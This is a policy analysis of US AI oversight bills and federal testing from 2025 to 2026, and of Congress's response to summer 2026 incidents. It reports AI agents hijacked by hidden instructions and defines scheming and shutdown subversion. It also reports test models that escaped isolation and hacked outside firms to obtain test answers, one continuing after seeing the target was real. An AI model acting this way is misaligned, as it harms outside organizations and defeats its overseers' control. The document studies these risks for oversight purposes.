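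The flaw-reporting bill would give the researcher who found the Zulu jailbreak somewhere to send her evidence, and it would have experts develop norms for when to make such findings public. But reporting would remain voluntary, and developers would have no duty to respond. Like the four earlier bills, this one contains no safe harbor, so the developer could still close her account or sue her.

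## The Hawley-Blumenthal bill for mandatory government testing

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Senate's AI hearing of May 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025). It would bar developers from releasing their largest models unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. None of the 2024 bills would have forced a company to let anyone test its model. However, the 2025 bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test.

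### Who would have to take part

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run is also covered. The bill doesn't define substantial modification, so it might cover a medical company that retrained a very large open model on patient records, or someone who removed the model's safeguards and posted the result online.

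Developers would have to participate in the program and hand over any materials the Secretary requested that were needed to run it. These could include the system's code, training data, weights (the parameters that training produces) and design details. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, refuses the department's request for the weights, and releases the model anyway. After 30 days, it owes at least $1 million per day, or $30 million. The bill doesn't specify whether the refusal and the release are separate violations. If they are, the minimum for those 30 days could be $60 million, and the fines for refusing would have started before the release.

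A full year of fines at the basic rate would total $365 million. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the fine is high enough to stop large companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. That may be optimistic, because $365 million is less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year. Whether the fine deterred such a company would depend on whether the government charged more than the minimum.

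### Loss of control and scheming

The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This term covers loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary will use the system as a weapon. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets. Laboratory tests can hardly measure this damage. For example, testers can check whether a model can do an accountant's work, but they can't learn from this how many accountants will lose their jobs.

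The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
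- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the last item requires harm. If an airline tells its chatbot to discuss only flights and a customer gets it to write a poem, the chatbot has deviated from a rule. Most successful jailbreaks would also meet the definition. The department would have to grade incidents by severity, because otherwise almost every model would appear nearly certain to escape control.

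Scheming is behavior that deceives the people who design or operate a system. The bill's examples are hiding true capabilities and objectives, and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Scheming is a particular problem for testing because a model that conceals an ability can make the test worthless. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of hacking problems in ordinary use, but only 40 percent when the prompt mentions a safety evaluation. Testers would have good reason to suspect concealment, but would first need to rule out simpler causes, such as the extra wording making the problems harder to follow.

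### The testing program

The department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would offer "standardized and classified" testing. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers', and their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks that people are likely to try. This is a much higher standard than at DEF CON in 2023, where volunteers had 50 minutes each.

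The program would also arrange independent third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations", but only "to the extent feasible", so the department could omit them. The bill doesn't explain what "blind" means. It could mean that testers don't know whose model they are examining, as at DEF CON, or that developers don't know the questions in advance. The third-party assessments would be classified, so outside evaluators would presumably need security clearances.

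Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the tests found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would summarize the test results, recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If the department took the full 90 days to open the program, it would have only 270 days to test models, draw conclusions and write the plan. The department would then update the plan at least once a year until the program ended, seven years after enactment, unless Congress renewed it.

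The most contentious task concerns artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, match or exceed human thinking in most fields, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called this ominous. The bill would let the department propose nationalization but not take over a company.

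### Participation or approval

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet and doesn't require an official to approve a release, but many press accounts described it as stricter than that. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria", and would fine developers for operating without "government clearance". Reason described testing and approval before deployment.

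MIRI, a research nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, comes closer to the bill's text in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), where it presents the bill mainly as a requirement to disclose information before deployment. This slightly overstates the requirement, because a developer must provide materials only "on request" from the Secretary.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gives the department everything it wants. A red team then finds that the model can plan an effective attack on a power grid, and the department describes this in its report. The bill would not stop the developer from releasing the model the next day. The department could warn Congress, but the bill would not let it order a repair or a delay.

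However, officials might gain informal control over releases. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The bill partly supports his argument because it doesn't define participation, limit how long a test may take or provide a way to contest a request. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more information, and the developer would risk $1 million a day by releasing the model before answering. The department might also write rules that made finishing the tests a condition of participation. A court could decide that such rules went beyond the law, but a company might lose months waiting for a ruling.

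The bill also has no separate starting date for the bar on deployment. Read literally, the bar would apply immediately, although the program might not exist for another 90 days. The bill doesn't exempt models already on sale either. Congress would probably need to fix both problems in a markup.

### Outside testers and models used inside a company

Under the bill, to deploy a system means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". The more natural reading is that this covers letting outsiders use a model, whether they are customers or volunteers at a public red-teaming event. A narrower reading would exclude such an event if the model stayed on the developer's own servers and testers only sent it prompts. But that reading would also exclude commercial chatbots, which work the same way and which the sponsors clearly meant to cover.

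A developer that intended to sell a model later would have a weak argument that a free test isn't a deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill has no exemption for research, so a cautious company would join the program before inviting outside testers. Joining would be a small burden if it took a week, but could rule out early outside testing if it took six months.

The ban would not apply to models that a company uses only internally, because the bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. MIRI criticized the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company starts training a system or using it internally, since a dangerous system could cause harm before any customer had access to it.

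The bill's text may cover more than MIRI suggests. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run for a system intended for commerce. On this reading, the Secretary could request information about a model still in training. But the bill doesn't require companies to announce training runs, so the department might not know what to ask for. A company could also argue that the law doesn't cover a model it never intended to sell, though the department could answer that a model used to write commercial software is still for use in commerce.

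### Why the Energy Department

The department runs 17 national laboratories and looks after the country's nuclear weapons. An earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate), listed the department's qualifications, including more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the laboratories, some of the world's most powerful computers, and classified systems for maintaining the nuclear stockpile.

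That bill, from July 2024, would have created a program to evaluate AI risks to safety and security. These risks included a system's ability to help produce nuclear weapons information, generate malware, deceive a human operator or act autonomously against human intentions. The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for all of the department's AI work, and it called for hiring and training at least 500 researchers. It did not require developers to submit their models. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

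Hawley and Blumenthal kept the department as the evaluator and added the compulsory duties. But their bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The department would therefore have to take staff and computers from other work unless Congress paid for the program separately.

The department's expertise would matter most for nuclear risks. Its weapons scientists, who have access to classified data, could judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a nuclear bomb would work. The department's advantage is smaller for cyberattacks, where other agencies and private firms also have experience, and it has no obvious advantage in assessing effects on civil liberties or labor markets.

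### The argument over classified results

The sponsors promised more public information than their bill guarantees. In the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley argued that the bill would leave Congress and the American people better informed about risks, and Blumenthal said it would give the public the information it needed. The table lists what each group would receive under the bill.

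| Recipient | What the bill guarantees |
|---|---|
| The developer | A formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identified |
| Congress | A plan that summarizes the test results, with updates at least once a year |
| Independent evaluators | A part in classified assessments, where feasible |
| The public | Nothing |

The department could release an unclassified summary, because the bill doesn't prohibit publication. But the bill doesn't require a summary, nor does it require the plan for Congress to be unclassified.

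There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A red team's evidence that a model can help make a weapon may include instructions for making it. A published jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed it. Published test questions could end up in training data, the problem Gary Marcus raised in 2023. Companies may also be more willing to share trade secrets with a program that keeps them confidential.

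These reasons apply to prompts, answers and designs, but they are much weaker for basic facts, such as which model the department tested, which kinds of risk it examined and how serious the problems were. Without those facts, customers could not choose a safer product and outside scientists could not criticize a poor test.

Secrecy matters more in this bill than it would in an approval regime, where the department could give the public some protection by blocking a dangerous model, even if the results stayed secret. Under S. 2938 the department could not block the model, and the developer could release it knowing that customers might never learn of the bad report. Members of Congress could learn of it and legislate, but that would take time, and their aides would need clearances to read any classified findings.

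Lawmakers and campaigners had a similar dispute with the White House in 2026. In August, several senators asked the administration to explain its policy on access to frontier models. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and called for a public framework, set in law, for evaluating models. Congress could use the same format for test results, putting the general findings in the public part and the dangerous details in the annex.

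In September, more than two dozen advocates asked the White House to publish the details of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it had described only to a few technology companies. They said the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy also sued to obtain the framework.

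Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that led the September letter, had welcomed S. 2938 a year earlier. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, praising the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. The two positions are compatible because the letter asked for the rules of the review, not every result. S. 2938 would put some of the rules in public law, including who must participate and what the department may request, but would leave the tests to the department.

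### Delay, stolen weights and missed models

Reason objected that developers would spend time and money on safety measures that they could otherwise spend on maintaining America's lead in AI. The burden would depend on how the department ran the program. Testing might add no delay if it ran alongside a company's own checks, but a backlog at an understaffed office could hold up every large American model at once. The bill sets no deadline for completing a test, and adding one would be a simple way to limit delays.

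The most detailed case against handing over weights came in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which responded to a broader draft bill that had copied the Hawley-Blumenthal program. It argued that weights condense billions of dollars of investment into a file that fits on a thumb drive, and that giving the government a copy creates another target for spies. It cited 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Department of Energy between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into some of the department's networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

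This record shows a real risk, although the figures for 2010 to 2014 are old and developers also suffer breaches. The Secretary could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers without requesting the weights, but the bill doesn't require this or set a security standard for the files. By contrast, the 2024 Department of Energy bill required "robust cybersecurity measures" and the protection of information that companies shared.

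The think tank also complained that the program would duplicate CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. It wanted testing to remain voluntary and opposed what it called an "FDA for AI models". Since S. 2938 has no approval step, the comparison with drug regulation exaggerates the bill's effect. The duplication objection is stronger, because the bill doesn't mention CAISI or explain how the two programs would divide the work.

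A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and Biometric Update suggested that this is why the sponsors let the Secretary propose a new definition. That safeguard is weak, because a new definition requires a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the President must normally sign. Congress could take longer to approve a new definition than developers took to make the old one obsolete.

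Testing before release also misses problems that appear only in use. Daniel Ho, a Stanford University researcher whom Biometric Update cites, wanted Congress to combine testing with a system for reporting harmful events. S. 2938 has no such system. The flaw-reporting bill of June 2026 could provide part of one, but its reports would be voluntary.

The sponsors mostly responded by criticizing the present system. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), Hawley argued that it lets "corporations do whatever they want", at the expense of workers and the public. Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. These arguments support some form of compulsory oversight, but they don't address the security of weights or give a reason to classify the results.

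### The bill's progress to December 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favored light regulation. Earlier that month, Cruz had introduced a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules for up to a decade. The referral was a serious obstacle because a chair decides which bills the committee considers.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the bill's second cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, since she chaired one of the committee's subcommittees. That month Blackburn also released the draft that the Foundation for American Innovation criticized. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes an Energy Department program with the same name, duties and bar on deployment as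 the one in S. 2938. Including the program in a draft of nearly 300 pages gave it another route through Congress, but tied it to disputes over copyright, children's safety and liability. In June, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the original referral as the latest action on S. 2938.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into websites and other systems, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they argued the incidents had ended any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The incidents strengthened their case for outside scrutiny, but are not evidence that this program would have caught the problem.

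Neither House Speaker Mike Johnson nor President Trump was persuaded. Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess and warned against smothering American innovation. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the main Senate proposals, including Hawley's, had a timetable for a vote.

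S. 2938 also competed with a safety bill that Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse reported that people familiar with the talks considered Cruz's bill the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election. By September 29, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The next day Hawley used a hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

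As of early December 2026, S. 2938 had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

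## The federal AI testing center and the attempts to put it into law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST in the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models by agreement with developers. This testing is separate from the Energy Department program that Hawley and Blumenthal want. No statute created the center, and it cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

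### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 compelled companies to share some information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the model's results in red-team tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Until NIST had written guidelines for red-teaming, developers had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons.

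The order did not set a passing score, so a developer could report a bad result and still release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, survived the repeal. It tested models itself instead of relying on companies' reports. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and both companies kept the final decision on when to release a model.

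The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. In one test, o1 solved 18 of 40 publicly available hacking exercises (45 percent), while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35 percent). A gap of four exercises is weak evidence of a real difference. The testers published these results about two weeks after o1 went on sale, so customers and Congress could not consider them before the release.

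Another of the institute's tests shows that a tester who tries only familiar attacks, or tries each one only once, can badly underestimate the danger. An AI agent that reads someone's email may encounter a message with hidden instructions, such as to send the user's files to a stranger. In January 2025 the institute published a study of these "hijacking" attacks on agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the best of the new attacks that red-teamers designed for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent over 25.

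### A new name and new priorities

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The old standards were voluntary and had not legally limited anyone.

CAISI has continued much of the work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and studying risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The following month, the administration's AI Action Plan asked it to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

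CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission. CAISI compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

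The findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, though developers in both countries have since released much stronger ones. Outsiders cannot fully check the results because some test questions are private. The choice of subject also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. A reader who saw only this evaluation would learn more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones, though the choice of subject doesn't make the results wrong.

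### Voluntary access in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to their models. Don Beyer, a co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, objected that voluntary access lets companies release models without meaningful evaluation. Under a voluntary system, any company can decline outside testing, and those whose own tests have gone badly have the most reason to do so.

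The administration also kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc". Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for details in October. Without the framework's terms, Congress cannot tell how long testers get with a model or whether they test the finished version.

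Some evidence suggests that voluntary testing can work. According to OpenAI, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and later red-teamed the released version. In July 2025, it found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with a hijacking attack, CAISI's testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A cooperative company may give testers more technical help than one that is only obeying an order. But early access did not uncover the flaws before release, and this example can't show what a less cooperative company would have done.

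Trump mainly argued that companies understood the need to police themselves. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

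The accord mainly covers audits, so it does not replace CAISI's tests of the models. A good auditor might still notice if a company had refused to cooperate with the center.

Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Existing laws let prosecutors and regulators act against many harms, but they don't give CAISI a right to examine a model before it harms anyone.

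House Speaker Mike Johnson supported self-regulation partly because he feared losing America's lead over China. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he had never used a chatbot, and he told journalists that Congress was not the expert because "we are not in the frontier labs with them". This lack of expertise is a reason for lawmakers to be careful about writing technical rules and to fund a government office whose staff can examine the models.

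### The House bill to authorize CAISI

In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to authorize the AI Safety Institute, but neither bill became law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the House AI task force, led another attempt in 2026. The House Science Committee approved his CAISI bill unanimously on June 25, at the same markup as the flaw-reporting bill. Obernolte's bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but keep the initials.

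The main disagreement was about money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress had provided up to $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year. Committee chair Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

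If each specialist costs roughly $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $20 million would employ about 80 people and leave nothing for computing. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, then withdrew that amendment too because the right number was unclear. He expected to settle the funding before the bill reached the House floor.

A statute would give the center some protection. In 2025 Lutnick changed its name and priorities without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could do the same or move its staff to other work. If a law listed the center's duties, the secretary would have to carry them out or ask Congress to change them. Companies and prospective employees could also expect the center to last beyond the current administration.

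However, a law would not guarantee CAISI funding, because an authorization only permits spending and Congress has to supply the money in separate appropriations. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, closed despite having its own statute. Putting CAISI into law also would not by itself require any developer to submit a model, so it would not answer Beyer's objection.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also included the center in their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That gave the proposal a second way to pass Congress but tied it to the dispute over state AI laws. In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored a separate bill to put the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, cosponsored it.

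### The Thune-Klobuchar draft

In September 2026 some senators were considering much stronger powers as part of the safety bill that Ted Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader. Thune and Klobuchar had won committee approval in 2024 for a related bill that would have required developers of the highest-impact AI systems to certify their own compliance with federal standards.

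The new draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps. They also wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe model's release, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). A company could challenge such a decision in federal court.

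If CAISI found that a new model gave accurate help with a biological weapon in 3 of 100 attempts, the center could warn the developer under the present agreements, but the developer could still release the model. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask what the developer had done about the problem and, if the answer was poor, try to stop the release. The government would then need evidence that could withstand a court challenge, and a testing office with $10 million a year might struggle to produce it for several large companies at once.

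OpenAI was the draft's strongest supporter among the companies. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. This worry makes more sense for the duty of care than for the power to block a release. If the law left "reasonable" undefined, companies could argue that their usual practices met the standard. How much the law constrained them would then depend on whether the government ran its own tests or only read the companies' accounts of theirs.

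The negotiators described the bill differently. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz emphasized biological and nuclear threats, a focus that would leave out much of what worried other lawmakers, such as agents escaping human control. He also wanted a federal standard to deal with what he called a "patchwork" of state laws, and the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. He later called for "independent judges" in AI safety, which could mean courts or outside evaluators.

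Thune favored a "light touch" but said guardrails made sense for frontier models. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote soon.

### Cantwell's framework for federal testing

Cantwell had commented on the draft but did not take part in the negotiations. In September she called for scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop biological or nuclear weapons. On October 7 she released a six-point framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts it with the White House's emphasis on voluntary standards.

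NIST would write the standards, including safeguards against models escaping a secure test environment. Government and outside testers would then test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies followed the standards. Continuous testing could catch problems that appear only after release, but it would cost much more than a single test.

An aide to the committee's Democrats suggested dividing the work by subject. National security experts would test whether models can help with biological and nuclear weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. This makes sense because tests for deception mostly don't require classified knowledge.

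| | Thune-Klobuchar draft | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' main duty | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | Meet NIST's standards, disclose risks and report safety incidents |
| Government's power over an unsafe model | Block its release, subject to a court challenge | Undecided; an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties |
| State AI laws | Override those on certain risks | Cantwell opposes overriding them if the federal standard is weak |
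| Text in autumn 2026 | A draft that the negotiators had not released | Principles, without legislative text |

Cantwell's framework goes further than the Senate bill she supported earlier in the year, which would put CAISI into law and rely on voluntary standards. But it does not settle whether the government could stop a release, the question that divides these proposals most clearly. Cantwell has chaired the Commerce Committee before and could do so again under a Democratic majority, so her framework may matter more in a later Congress than in this one.

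### The position in early December 2026

On September 10 the Thune-Klobuchar bill seemed about a week from introduction, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress. On the day of the White House accord, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

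As of early December, neither the House CAISI bill nor the Thune-Klobuchar draft had become law, and Cantwell's framework was still a set of principles. CAISI continued to depend on voluntary agreements.

The annual defense bill offered another route, because Congress passes one almost every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried to use it this way. Such exemptions let competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as printed on December 8, includes a pilot program on data security for AI systems in its title on research and testing. That title has no section on CAISI or on testing commercial frontier models, though the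 bill also has a separate division for "other matters".

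## How Congress responded to the AI incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Members of Congress responded with a shutdown bill, several letters and a Senate hearing. Most of what they knew about the incident came from the companies involved.

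### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 and suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced, and the models apparently attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI published a fuller report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems.

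After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how its models broke into the real systems of three organizations, starting in April. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims. But one older model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

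Congress learned of these events from the companies, which chose what to search for and what to publish. Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, later wrote to OpenAI that its agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on May 26, eight weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and the two affected organizations the company reached had not detected anything either.

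One government office, the UK's AI Security Institute, did add to the evidence. According to a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), the institute reported two unauthorized actions by agents running on an OpenAI model. Both happened during the institute's own tests and involved real outside accounts or services.

### The kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had co-chaired the House AI task force, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. The draft is dated July 13, before the public knew of the break-in.

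The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would cover companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off a user, stop a system from running or shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security after learning of it. Covered incidents include:

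- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- loss of control over a system
- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The department would have to report every order to Congress, giving lawmakers an account that didn't come directly from the developer.

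The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It could also impose smaller fines, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine and no maximum.

The kill switch bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. The government could have argued that the test ended when the models left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have disputed that argument. Some exclusion makes sense, because red-teamers provoke bad behavior on purpose and would otherwise have to report it every time they succeeded. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that stay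 contained and apply the bill to any test that affects outsiders.

A shutdown capability also works only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI was running the test itself, but its agents spent more than four days on the internet, according to the letter from Casar's office.

The reporting deadline has a similar weakness because it starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. Anthropic identified its incidents on July 24 and published them six days later, so a 15-day rule would not have revealed the April break-in any sooner. OpenAI's case is less clear because an internal team noticed unauthorized communication among the models in late May but did not escalate it. Lawyers could argue over whether the company was aware at that point.

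Rep. Ted Lieu argued that powerful AI systems can go rogue, behave very dangerously or even resist human intervention, and that kill switches were needed to prevent catastrophic harm, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In early August he told CNBC that Congress had to pass the kill switch bill that year because the most advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

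### Meetings, briefings and letters

Some lawmakers first questioned OpenAI in private. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July. *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reported on July 30 that he had discussed the breach and future oversight with lawmakers. Such meetings produce no sworn testimony or public transcript.

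On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing as soon as possible. They wanted to know how the models had got past the safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). The chair's support gave the request more weight than an ordinary letter.

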